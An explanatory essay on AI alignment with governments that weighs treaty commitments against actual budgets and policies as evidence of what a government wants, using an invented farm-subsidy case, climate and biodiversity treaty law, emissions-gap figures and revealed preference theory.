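# Treaty commitments or actual conduct: which shows what a government wants an AI system to do?

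## What is the question, and why does it arise for AI?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what the people they act for want. Governments are a difficult case because their formal promises to other countries often conflict with the laws they pass, the budgets they set and the permits they grant. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to limit global warming, and in the Kunming-Montreal framework of 2022 they promised to halt the loss of nature, but their policies fall well short of both promises. An AI system ordered to serve a government's aims must therefore take either the promises or the conduct as its guide, or find a way to avoid choosing between them.

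### The farm-payments case

In an invented example, an agriculture ministry uses an AI planning agent, which is software that accepts instructions in ordinary language and works through long tasks on its own. An official types: "Allocate next year's farm payments in line with the government's aims."

The ministry pays 1 billion a year, in the national currency, to 40,000 farms. Some of that money rewards practices that harm nature, such as draining wet meadows or spreading more fertiliser than the crop can take up. Four years ago these payments came to 300 million. The government promised at a United Nations conference, and again in its national biodiversity strategy, to cut them to 150 million by 2030. Each of the three budgets since then has raised them, first to 320 million, then 340 and 360 million. The environment ministry drafted the promise, while the agriculture and finance ministries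 drafted the budgets, which parliament passed. Nobody has withdrawn the promise or announced a change of mind.

The agent has access to all of these documents. Next year's figure should fall if the government's aims are the ones in its promise, but hold steady or rise if they are the ones reflected in its budgets. The agent can't tell from the instruction which to use, because the official wrote "aims" without saying where to look for them.

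Real governments end up in a similar position. The United Kingdom pressed for ambitious action at the Montreal talks and is now on track to meet three of the 23 targets, according to the National Herald's *COP 17*. Conservation campaigners point to weaker rules on what builders must do for wildlife and to the government's refusal to ban bottom trawling outright in marine protected areas. A government spokesperson pointed to £7 billion of funding for nature recovery and climate resilience. So the government's conduct alone gives mixed evidence of what it wants.

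### Principals, preferences and commitments

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from the law of agency, which developed around human agents such as brokers and employees. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cautions that, for software, this law is more useful as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet than as a set of rules to apply directly. In the farm case, it is unclear even who the principal is. The official who typed the instruction works for the ministry, but the instruction refers to the government's aims.

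An aligned system is an AI system that reliably does what its principal wants, where "wants" has to be defined because it can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, or moral values. These can differ even in simple cases. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for, but it was not what he wanted. Gabriel compares the six mainly for one person using one system. The list fits a ministry less well, since a ministry's instructions, intentions and behaviour may come from different people.

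A stated preference is what someone says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices imply they want, given the options they had. The two usually agree, but they conflict when, for example, a woman tells her friends that she wants to quit smoking and keeps buying cigarettes. Suppose she tells an AI shopping assistant to "order what I want for the week". The assistant would include cigarettes if it went by her purchase history, but not if it went by what she told her friends.

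Her purchases are arguably better evidence than her words, because she spends money on them. Her friends would probably answer that she is addicted, and Gabriel names addiction among the reasons why people choose things that harm them. A government has no addiction in that sense, but it may still spend against its declared aim to satisfy a coalition partner, for example, or because it cannot break a contract. Its budgets therefore need as much interpretation as her shopping does.

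For governments, the matching terms are commitment and conduct. A commitment is a goal or duty, legally binding or not, that a government has formally declared to other states. Conduct is what a government does through its laws, budgets, permits and enforcement. The promise to reach 150 million is a commitment, and the three budgets are conduct.

### What the Paris Agreement requires

The Kunming-Montreal framework and the Paris Agreement are quite different in law, though people often call the framework the "Paris Agreement for nature". Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) also uses the nickname, which is a fair enough description of the politics.

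The *Paris Agreement*, a treaty under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), binds the states that have joined it. Article 2 sets a collective goal of keeping global warming, measured from pre-industrial times, well below 2 °C and of trying to stop it at 1.5 °C. Each party writes its own climate plan and target, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC), as the treaty does not divide the goal among them.

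Article 4 sets out the duties attached to the NDC. Under paragraph 2, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs "that it intends to achieve". Parties must also pursue domestic measures to cut emissions or increase their removal from the air, "with the aim of achieving" what the NDC sets out. A new NDC is due every five years, and each is to go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". These paragraphs do not oblige a party to meet its target.

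That doesn't make the arrangement voluntary. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, went through the wording in an advisory opinion of July 2025 and found that both sentences of Article 4.2 bind each party individually. They bind in different ways, though. Preparing and communicating an NDC is an obligation of result, so a party that files nothing has broken the treaty. An obligation of conduct is a duty to try. A state breaches it by failing to use all the means at its disposal, and does not breach it if it used them and still fell short. ("Conduct" in this legal phrase means effort. It does not mean a government's whole record of laws and budgets.)

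The duty to pursue measures is a duty to try. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* describes it as an obligation to make best efforts to achieve the NDC. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, likewise finds "binding obligations of conduct in relation to mitigation" in the treaty. Mitigation usually means limiting emissions and increasing removals.

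The older Kyoto Protocol set binding individual emission targets for 37 states and the European Union, averaging a 5 per cent cut from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. The Court noted that a state may have committed an unlawful act by missing its target. When a state misses its NDC, the legal question is instead whether it really tried to meet it.

The Court rejected some participants' argument that a party may put whatever it likes in its NDC. Each party must do its utmost. The Court called the standard of care "stringent" and said it varies with a country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances. Together, the NDCs must be capable of meeting the 1.5 °C goal. An advisory opinion does not bind states in the way a judgment binds the parties to a dispute, but governments and courts will find it hard to ignore.

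An older duty, under the UNFCCC, is more relevant to the farm ministry. Developed countries must identify and periodically review their own policies that encourage higher greenhouse gas emissions, and the Court treats this duty as binding. Payments that reward heavy fertiliser use would plausibly fall under it, because fertilised soils give off nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. But the duty is only to review such payments, so a government could do so carefully and still keep them.

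### What the Kunming-Montreal framework requires

The *Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022) is the annex to decision 15/4, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, adopted in Montreal in December 2022. The framework itself is not a treaty. It contains four goals for 2050, which concern the state of ecosystems and species, sustainable use, the sharing of benefits from genetic resources, and the money and capacity to carry out the rest. It also contains 23 targets for 2030.

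Target 18 is the most relevant to farm payments. Governments are to identify, by 2025, the subsidies and other incentives that harm biodiversity, and then eliminate, phase out or reform them. They should cut these incentives by at least $500 billion a year by 2030, starting with the most harmful. Under Target 14, they should also progressively align public budgets with the whole framework.

The decision's wording is weaker than that of Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, which uses "shall". In the decision, the parties "urge" governments to implement the framework. The goals and targets are "global in nature", and each party "would contribute" to them in accordance with its national circumstances, priorities and capabilities. The $500 billion is therefore a world total, with no rule for dividing it among countries. In the invented case, by contrast, the figure of 150 million comes from the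 government itself.

Enforcement is also light. Governments submit national strategies and reports, and the parties review progress together in a way the text calls "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Governments "may" take the results into account when they revise their plans. At the first such review, in Yerevan in October 2026, the parties noted that the targets "will not be achieved" unless action speeds up rapidly, Carbon Brief reports. They still kept the $500 billion target, according to The Straits Times' *Countries reach COP17 deal to speed up biodiversity action*.

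The framework has some legal weight because the parties to the Convention, a binding treaty, decided to use it as their strategic plan for carrying out that treaty until 2030. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated certain decisions by the Paris parties as agreements on how to interpret the Paris Agreement, but it is unclear whether a court would treat decision 15/4 the same way. A government resisting it could point to the phrase about national circumstances and to a clause under which nothing in the framework changes any party's obligations under the Convention. It is hard to see how anyone could use the decision alone to compel the ministry to reach 150 million.

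### Four possible answers

The planning agent could follow the commitment. On this view, the promise shows the government's aims, and the budgets fall short of them. The government made the promise publicly, deliberately, and in the name of the whole state. Anyone who prefers this answer has to explain why a declaration to foreign governments should outweigh three budgets that an elected parliament passed afterwards.

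An AI system could follow the government's conduct. Budgets are recent, commit real money, and record what ministers settled on after arguing over everything else they wanted. At the close of the Yerevan talks, Astrid Schomaker, Executive Secretary of the Convention on Biological Diversity, said the test for governments was "what they change when they return home", according to the Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). She was urging governments to keep their promises, but someone who trusts deeds over declarations could use the same test to find out what governments want. However, an AI system guided by conduct will also continue the failures that a government regrets.

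The agent could instead follow only explicit instructions, applying the ministry's written payment rules and inferring nothing from treaties or past budgets. This leaves officials to decide what the government's aims are. In the farm case, however, the explicit instruction is to serve those aims, so an agent that won't interpret the word "aims" has very little guidance. If it falls back on last year's rules, the result may be much the same as if it had followed the government's conduct.

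The agent's remaining option is to report the conflict and wait for an official to decide. It would show what the promise and the budgets each imply for next year's payments. This is a form of deference, which means leaving a decision to the principal even when the system judges the principal mistaken. Asking takes time, and someone has to settle who receives the question, because the official at the agriculture ministry works for one side of the disagreement.

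These approaches can be combined. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that carry out their principals' instructions but "refuse to take actions that violate the terms" of a designated treaty (quoted in *Mind The Gap*, 2026). The treaty limits what such an agent may do but does not set its goal, so the agent is not following the commitment in the full sense.

### Why scale matters

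Human advisers face the same ambiguity. A civil servant who took the treaty commitment seriously might write a memo recommending cuts, while a colleague might recommend the opposite. The minister reads both memos, and neither has any effect until someone signs it.

A planning agent can make far more decisions before anyone checks them. It applies one interpretation of "aims" to 40,000 payments at once, so an error in that interpretation will not average out as the errors of 40 advisers who disagree might. If other ministries use the same model to draft road plans or forestry permits, the error will affect those too. Gabriel cites an earlier warning that computer systems increasingly work too fast for people to evaluate each action. He adds that very fast systems may need to make sound decisions by default in situations where they have no instructions.

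Even before AI, a ministry could use a payment formula to apply one official's judgement to every farm in the country, so the difference AI makes is partly one of degree. But a formula is normally part of a published rule, where farmers, auditors and opposition politicians can find it and object. An AI agent's interpretation of a word in its instructions may not be recorded anywhere unless the ministry requires the agent to report it.

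An agent that acts at scale also changes the evidence about what the government wants. Suppose the agent follows past budgets and allocates 380 million to the harmful payments, and a busy official approves the plan. That allocation is now part of the government's conduct, and the following year the agent or its replacement will count it as further evidence of what the government wants. After a few rounds, the record could show a steady preference for harmful payments that no minister ever held. An agent that followed the promise would distort the record in the other direction, which would also make it hard to learn the government's own view from the budgets.

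## How far does government conduct fall short of the commitments?

In the farm ministry example, the government promised to cut harmful payments to 150 million by 2030, but its latest budget sets them at 360 million. It still has to cut 210 million, and the payments are rising. The published figures for real governments are harder to interpret because people use "gap" for three different comparisons.

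The ambition gap is the distance between a collective goal and the sum of national pledges. If every government kept its promise on harmful subsidies and the cuts still came to less than $500 billion a year, the shortfall would be an ambition gap. The implementation gap is the distance between national pledges and what current policies would deliver, as with the ministry's 210 million. Policies can also achieve more or less than expected, a difference that has no settled name but could be called a "results gap".

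Only the implementation gap compares what a government pledged with what it did. The ambition gap compares its pledge with the goal it signed, so a government can do everything it pledged and still have a large ambition gap. The results gap depends heavily on prices, technology and weather. If a ministry pays farmers to restore wet meadows and a drought follows, the meadows may not recover even though the ministry still wants them restored. An AI system trying to work out what a government wants should therefore look mainly at the implementation gap, which on climate is the smaller part of the total.

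### Most of the climate shortfall lies in the pledges

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the climate shortfall every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The executive summary of the 2026 edition, published on 21 October, is reproduced at least in part in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP concludes that the world can no longer hold warming to 1.5 °C with "no or limited" overshoot, meaning that warming exceeds the limit temporarily by less than 0.1 °C, if at all. It now measures pledges against the lowest overshoot it still considers possible. On that path, warming has a 66 per cent chance of peaking at no more than 1.7 to 1.8 °C and about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100.

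The table compares the cuts in global greenhouse gas emissions that UNEP's two main paths require with the cuts that governments have pledged. All cuts are relative to 2025, and the brackets give UNEP's ranges.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the lowest 1.5 °C overshoot | 18% (15–36%) | 45% (30–60%) |
| Needed to stay below 2 °C | 11% (0–23%) | 24% (9–51%) |
| Delivered if governments fully carry out their NDCs | 5–8% | 11–15% |

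The pledges fall outside the whole range for the 1.5 °C path. They fall inside the range for 2 °C, though well short of its central figure, so the ambition gap looks worse against the 1.5 °C part of the Paris goal than against the 2 °C part.

UNEP also estimates how much warming policies and pledges would lead to. Current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If governments fully implemented their NDCs and kept up similar efforts afterwards, the figure would be 2.6 °C. If they also met their net-zero targets, which are promises to balance emissions and removals by some later date, it would be about 2.1 °C.

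If every government met its pledge under the Paris Agreement (its NDC), warming would be 0.2 °C lower than under current policies, which put the world 1.3 °C above the 1.5 °C limit. Most of the remaining gap exists because governments have not pledged large enough cuts, so the Paris shortfall is weak evidence that they say one thing and do another.

Net-zero targets make the shortfall harder to judge. Current policies would lead to 0.7 °C more warming than if governments kept all their promises, including these targets. Most of the new NDCs link to net-zero dates between 2040 and 2070, most commonly 2050, according to The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026). A government can't yet have missed a 2050 target, and its present policies may be a slow start or no start at all. An AI system told to follow the government's climate commitment would have to decide whether that meant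 the NDC or the net-zero target, and the two can call for quite different policies today.

Some countries can also fall far short of their pledges even when the gap for the world as a whole is small. NewClimate Institute's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (2025) compares policies with pledges for 25 countries, counting the EU as one. In nine of them, including Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, conduct conflicts with the promise, because even the lowest emissions projected under current policies were above the unconditional target for 2030. An unconditional target is one that a government offers without asking for outside money or help. Six more countries might meet their targets, depending on where in the projected range their emissions fall.

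### How analysts project emissions, and how far to trust them

A warming projection begins with a list of policies or pledges. *Holding the course in a shifting world* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, counts officially implemented policies and leaves out plans that a government has only announced. Its pledge scenario replaces those policies with the NDC targets. Models of energy use, industry and land then turn each list into emissions for the next decade or so. Few policies or pledges cover 2080, so analysts must also assume how hard governments will try for the rest of the century. A climate model turns the emissions into a range of temperatures.

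Each step from measuring emissions to projecting warming adds uncertainty. UNEP estimates 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other gases by their warming effect, plus or minus 5.5 billion. That margin is over 9 per cent of the total, not much less than the cut governments have pledged for 2035. The later steps add more uncertainty. In its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), Climate Action Tracker, a group of independent analysts, projects 2.7 °C of warming under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C.

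The range of projected warming for the group's scenario in which governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets overlaps almost entirely with the range for current policies. The two scenarios can still be distinguished, because if the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the models assume, both figures will be too low by roughly the same amount. We can therefore be fairly confident that meeting the pledges would reduce warming, but much less confident about the exact temperature in either scenario.

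Changes in projected warming from one year to the next deserve more suspicion, because an AI system could mistake modellers' revisions for governments changing their minds. Climate Action Tracker's figure for current policies fell by 0.1 °C in 2025, largely because the group changed how it extends China's emissions to 2100, according to *Little change in warming outlook now for four years*. The figure rose by 0.1 °C again in 2026, mostly because of new historical data and refined projections. UNEP's projections fell by 0.3 °C in 2025, and a third of that came from a change of method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

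The same pledges can look very different depending on the yardstick. In October 2026 the UN's climate secretariat published its own synthesis of the new NDCs, covering 154 countries and 71 per cent of global emissions. According to the synthesis, the pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent with the conditional parts included. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) compares this with a required cut of roughly 60 per cent. On UNEP's figures, the pledges supply between a quarter and a third of what is needed. The synthesis counts from 2019, when emissions were lower, and the 60 per cent comes from older pathways with less overshoot. Both comparisons are defensible, but a headline that quotes one without its base year is not very informative.

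Measured results are even less direct evidence of what governments intend. Total emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly, but a fall in land-use emissions "slightly overcompensates" for that and other increases, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Part of that fall occurred because wildfires had been exceptionally active in 2024, not because of a government decision.

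However, policies do have effects that researchers can separate from luck. UNEP's analysis of more than 220 policy evaluations found that electricity-sector policies cut emissions by an average of 9 per cent compared with what would have happened without them, Mail & Guardian reports. Carbon taxes and emissions trading cut them by 5 to 13 per cent. The results varied widely by policy design and location, so a carbon tax's rate and exemptions are better evidence of a government's intentions than the fact that the tax exists.

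### A gap can close because the promise has gone

The implementation gap appeared to narrow in 2026, but UNEP warns against reading this as progress. The United States has now left the Paris Agreement for the second time and no longer has an NDC, so UNEP replaced the American pledge in its global calculation with projections of current American policy. Apart from that change, policies overall moved little closer to pledges.

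In a hypothetical case, one country pledges to cut its emissions to 80 million tonnes, but its policies lead to 100 million. A second country pledges 50 million and is on course to meet that. Together they have pledged 130 million and are heading for 150 million, so the implementation gap is 20 million. If the first country withdraws its pledge, analysts replace it with the 100 million its policies lead to. The combined pledge figure rises to 150 million and the implementation gap falls to zero, although expected emissions haven't changed. If the two countries' shared goal was 90 million, the 20 million has moved into the ambition gap, which grows from 40 to 60 million.

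UNEP's warming projections changed in the same way. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.8 °C of warming under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if the NDCs were fully implemented. A year later, the policy figure was still 2.8 °C, but the gap had narrowed because weaker pledges raised the pledge figure to 2.6 °C.

The American withdrawal accounts for only part of that rise. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) quotes UNEP as also attributing it to revised estimates of historical emissions. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds only 0.06 to 0.07 °C to warming by 2100. This is not a fully independent check, because UNEP also uses Climate Action Tracker's data.

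The narrower gap is therefore misleading as a measure of climate progress, but it is more useful as evidence of what a government wants. The Trump administration has ordered coal-fired power stations to stay open longer than planned and ended tax credits for wind and solar projects, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. While the pledge stood, someone could have argued that these policies were a lapse from the government's real aim, but that is much harder to argue now that the government has abandoned it. However, an AI system that treated a small gap as a sign of good faith would rate a government more highly for abandoning its promise than for keeping it and falling a little short.

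A gap can also shrink because analysts change the target. Under UNEP's new benchmark, the 2035 gap between emissions under the NDCs, including their conditional parts, and the path to 1.5 °C is 16 billion tonnes. It would have been 25 billion against the path in the 2025 report. UNEP had a good reason to replace the old path, which assumed cuts starting in 2020 that never happened, but the change means that past failure to cut emissions has in effect made the present pledges look closer to the goal. The new path also allows more warming in the middle of the century and relies on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2100, which UNEP isn't sure is possible.

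### What Antalya left standing

Governments could have restated or revised their collective promises at COP31, the climate conference in Antalya that ended on 22 November 2026. The Turkish and Australian presidencies proposed an "Antalya pact" to set the political direction. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The pact therefore has no standing, and the conference produced no collective statement reaffirming the need to limit warming to 1.5 °C, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

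The conference left earlier commitments in place. The Paris Agreement's temperature goal needs no annual renewal, and the 2023 Dubai agreement to move away from fossil fuels remains on the record. Delegates also settled 36 other agenda items, according to the presidency, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They did not agree on guidance for what NDCs should contain, or on the programme meant to raise ambition and improve implementation, so both go to the next conference.

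The collapse does not mean that governments had stopped wanting the goal. Those who blocked the pact said they were defending an earlier commitment against a weaker text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), however, report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its faults, and that the EU's threat to walk out caused it to fail. The presidency's sources told Turkish journalists that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then raised objections about trade. On any of these accounts, a government that wanted more climate action could have refused to sign, and an AI system would need the negotiating history to know that.

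A year before Antalya, governments committed to triple their funding for adaptation to climate change by 2035. In Antalya they failed to agree on a baseline, so no one can yet measure whether, or how far, their funding falls short. Governments may find such commitments appealing partly for this reason.

### Nature targets rely on governments' own marks

The headline result is worse for nature than for climate, and less evidence supports it. The *State of Biodiversity Action* report of October 2026 found that one of the Kunming-Montreal framework's 23 targets was on course. Fewer than half of the assessed national targets were on track, and subsidies that harm nature continued.

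The count of one in 23 compares the state of the world with a collective goal. It therefore combines the effects of weak national targets, policies that governments never adopted and policies that did not work, and can't show how much each contributed. The share of national targets on track comes closer to measuring an implementation gap, because it compares governments' progress with their own targets.

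Governments rated fewer than half of their targets as on track, but they were assessing their own progress and have obvious reasons to overstate it. A target as vague as "strengthen the protection of wetlands" makes that easy. The true share is therefore probably lower, although a government could occasionally understate its progress, for example in the hope of attracting funding. The count also leaves out targets that nobody assessed, and it seems unlikely that those are the ones going best.

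Governments also report on themselves under the Paris Agreement. Elliott (2026), in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, uses those reports to examine whether the largest economies are on track. Outsiders can check a country's claims by estimating its emissions from its fuel use. They cannot do the same for wetlands, fisheries and soil together, because nature has no common unit equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide.

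Subsidies should be an exception, since they are sums of money in public budgets. But the $500 billion target isn't divided among countries, so a country that hasn't set its own figure has no precise commitment to be measured against. The hypothetical farm ministry, with its 150 million, is easier to judge than many real ones. Governments nevertheless kept the target at the COP17 conference in Yerevan. The Convention's secretariat calls the outcome the Yerevan Pathway and presents it as a plan to speed up action. Governments have therefore kept a commitment that their conduct contradicts, whereas the United States resolved the same contradiction on climate by dropping its commitment.

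In 2010 the parties to the Convention adopted an earlier set of 20 targets for 2020, known as the Aichi targets. The Convention's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020) found that the world had fully achieved none of them and partially achieved six. One of the failures was a target to eliminate, phase out or reform harmful subsidies, an earlier version of the present one.

With the Aichi targets, much as on climate, a government could keep many of its own promises while the collective goal failed, because national targets could be easier than the global ones. Governments reported that they were on course to meet or exceed more than a third of their national targets. But fewer than a quarter of the national targets matched the Aichi targets well in scope and ambition, and only about a tenth both matched and were on track.

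### Are the commitments "largely unmet"?

Governments are falling short of their collective goals, but some are on course to exceed their national pledges. UNEP expects six members of the G20 group of large economies to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. In its 2025 assessment, NewClimate Institute was less sure about China and South Africa, but it also found that some countries were so comfortably on course that they could substantially strengthen their targets.

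Meeting a target may require very little. Türkiye is on UNEP's list, yet it had the second-largest increase in emissions of any country in 2025, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). India has a target for emissions relative to the size of its economy, and UNEP projects that its total emissions will rise even as it meets that target. If a country cuts emissions per unit of output by 40 per cent while its economy doubles, its total emissions rise by a fifth.

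A country where many people are still poor can have good reasons to set an easy target. But meeting an easy target is weak evidence that a government wants to achieve the Paris goal. Japan and the UK, both on NewClimate Institute's list of countries off track, may be trying harder than some of the governments that will meet their targets, in which case counting kept promises would rank them in the wrong order.

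The fall in projected warming since 2015 is the best evidence against a wholly bleak reading. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming by 2100 was 3 to 3.5 °C, according to UNEP's 2025 report, which *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* discusses. Under current policies, it is now 2.8 °C. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's claim that the agreement played a key role in the fall.

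That claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. In its favour, the evaluations of climate policies show real reductions, and many governments adopted such policies after 2015 while citing their NDCs. But solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected, and cheap panels would have displaced some coal even without the treaty, although government support helped to make them cheap. Changes in method also account for part of the fall.

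The rule that each NDC should go further than the last has had little effect recently. Mail & Guardian reports that Mexico was the only G20 country to raise its 2030 target in its new plan. The new NDCs imply a pace of cuts "not significantly higher" than the previous round's, according to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. Climate Action Tracker says collective action has essentially stalled for five years. The treaty probably contributed to the decade's improvement, but nobody has shown how much.

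The same doubt applies to individual governments. A government may approve solar farms to keep a climate promise or because they are the cheapest source of power, and its permits and emissions figures will not show which reason it had.

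## What can a government's conduct show about what it wants?

Revealed preference theory does not depend on knowing a government's reasons, which permits and emissions figures leave unclear. The economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed the theory in 1938, hoped to define preferences purely in terms of choice. He wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", which had grown out of theories about pleasure that nobody could measure. Most economists did not go that far, and Samuelson may later have changed his mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). But economists still use the theory to rank options based on a record of choices.

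### From choices to a ranking

In the simplest version, an observer concludes that a chooser ranks X at least as high as Y if the chooser ever picks X when Y is also available. This only produces a sensible ranking if the choices are consistent, and the usual test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Write C(A) for the option or options that a chooser would accept from a menu A. The axiom is then:

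If a government's choices from a menu containing both X and Y include X, then its choices from any other menu containing X will include X whenever they include Y.

Someone who chooses X when they could have had Y should not later turn down X for Y. A shopper who buys apples rather than pears on Monday, and pears rather than apples on Tuesday at the same prices, fails this test unless she likes them equally.

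Economists developed the theory for shoppers, and governments can fail the test for reasons that have little to do with what they want. Suppose ministers can set the harmful farm payments at 300 or 340 million, and they choose 340. The environment minister then proposes 150, and the others settle on 300 as a compromise, although 340 is still available. No ranking that puts one of these two sums above the other explains both decisions. The Stanford entry gives a similar example, in which a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes the apple if there is also an orange. Her taste in fruit is the same in both cases, so to understand her choices an observer has to know about her manners as well as the options she had.

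A stricter test, the strong axiom, covers longer chains of choices. If a consumer has chosen X over Y and Y over Z, she must not choose Z over X. The encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* explains that a consumer's purchases pass this test if and only if some ranking of her options can account for all of them. A coalition government whose parties take turns getting their way could easily fail it.

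Passing the tests does not show why a government made its choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* points out that the theory defines consistency as a property of choice itself, without reference to any motive. The ministry's three budgets of 320, 340 and 360 million are as consistent with a wish for higher harmful payments as with a wish for lower ones that the ministry could not get through parliament. A revealed preference ranks only the options the chooser had, and a published budget rarely lists the ones that ministers considered and rejected.

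### The case for trusting conduct

Conduct nevertheless has advantages as evidence, partly because it requires a government to give something up. The ministry cannot spend its 360 million on anything else, whereas it gave up very little on the day it promised to cut the payments. Auditors, journalists and AI systems can also check conduct in the accounts, but they cannot observe a minister's intentions directly.

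A government also has to choose between its aims when it sets a budget, but not when it makes declarations. It can announce in a single week that it will restore wetlands, raise farm incomes and lower taxes. If parliament then takes 20 million from wetland restoration to pay for more fertiliser, we learn something about how the government ranks wetlands against farming that we couldn't learn from a speech in favour of both.

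Spending is weaker evidence of what a minister wants than of what a shopper wants. A shopper who buys cigarettes pays for them herself, while a minister spends taxpayers' money and may lose more by angering a farmers' union than by wasting 20 million. A budget shows what ministers chose under that pressure, which may differ from what they would choose without it.

There is also a philosophical reason to rely more on conduct when judging what governments want than when judging what people want. Many philosophers think preferences are states of mind, so a person can want something her choices never show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these philosophers distinguish humans from institutions, which have no states of mind but may behave in ways we can interpret as choice. If a government has no state of mind, perhaps it has no hidden wish that its conduct could misrepresent.

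Anyone who relies on behaviour alone to judge what a government wants has to explain why spending should count for more than signing a treaty, since signing is also something a government does. The Stanford entry describes a similar view of individuals, which treats their answers to questions about their preferences as verbal behaviour, on a par with everything else they do.

### When the result depends on other states

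Climate policy raises a further difficulty, because what a country gets depends partly on what other countries do. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that a choice made under such conditions need not reveal how the chooser ranks the outcomes.

The problem appears in an example with two countries, each of which can cut its emissions or not. Each cut takes 4 from the payoff of the country that makes it and adds 3 to the payoff of each country. The table lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

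| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A does not cut | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

When either country cuts, both gain 3, but the one that cuts also loses 4. If both cut, as in the treaty outcome, each ends up with 2. But each country is 1 worse off if it cuts, whatever the other does. Both therefore refrain and get 0, although both would prefer the treaty outcome. With ten such countries, each would get 26 if all of them cut, but each would still lose 1 by cutting.

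This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines by the payoff order T > R > P > S. Here the payoffs are 3 for refraining while the other cuts (T), 2 for cutting together (R), 0 for refraining together (P), and −1 for cutting alone (S).

If both countries refrain from cuts, and each expected the other to refrain, an observer can infer that each prefers no cuts (0) to cutting alone (−1). The observer learns nothing about how they rank joint cuts (2) against no cuts, because neither country can choose joint cuts by itself. An AI system that took the lack of cuts as proof that the governments don't care about the climate would be wrong about both.

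In the original story, a prosecutor questions two prisoners separately. In the version in *Spiele, Gerechtigkeit und der allgemeine Wille* (Runciman and Sen, 1965), each gets six years if both confess and two years if neither does. If only one confesses, he gets one year and the other gets ten. The paper applies the story to Rousseau's distinction between the general will, which aims at the common good, and the particular will of each person. Each prisoner's general will is to stay silent, and his particular will is to confess.

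In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner can want an agreement to stay silent and still confess if no one can enforce it. The prisoner has the same aim whether or not the agreement can be enforced. If the same argument applies to states, a government can sign a climate treaty and then fail to cut emissions without having lied or changed its mind.

Runciman and Sen add that talking beforehand does not solve the problem, since each prisoner still gains by breaking his word. Both prisoners should therefore be willing to appoint a third party to hold them to the agreement. In the two-country example, a fine of 2 for failing to cut would be enough to make cutting the better choice for each country whatever the other did, so neither would have to pay it.

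So a government that falls short only because it is in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome penalties that apply to every government, including itself. But governments gave the Kunming-Montreal framework an explicitly "non-punitive" review process, which is some evidence that the dilemma doesn't explain all their shortfalls. They may have had other reasons to avoid penalties, such as distrust of whoever would impose them.

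The dilemma also gives only limited support for following the treaty. Each country prefers joint cuts to no cuts, but it also prefers no cuts to cutting alone. If an AI system cut one country's emissions while the other country did nothing, it would leave its own government with −1, that government's worst outcome. Even a government that sincerely wants an agreement may not want the one proposed. Runciman and Sen imagine a country where some cars have the steering wheel on the left and others on the right. Every driver would prefer either rule of the road to having none, but they disagree about which it should be. Governments can disagree in the same way about how to share out emission cuts.

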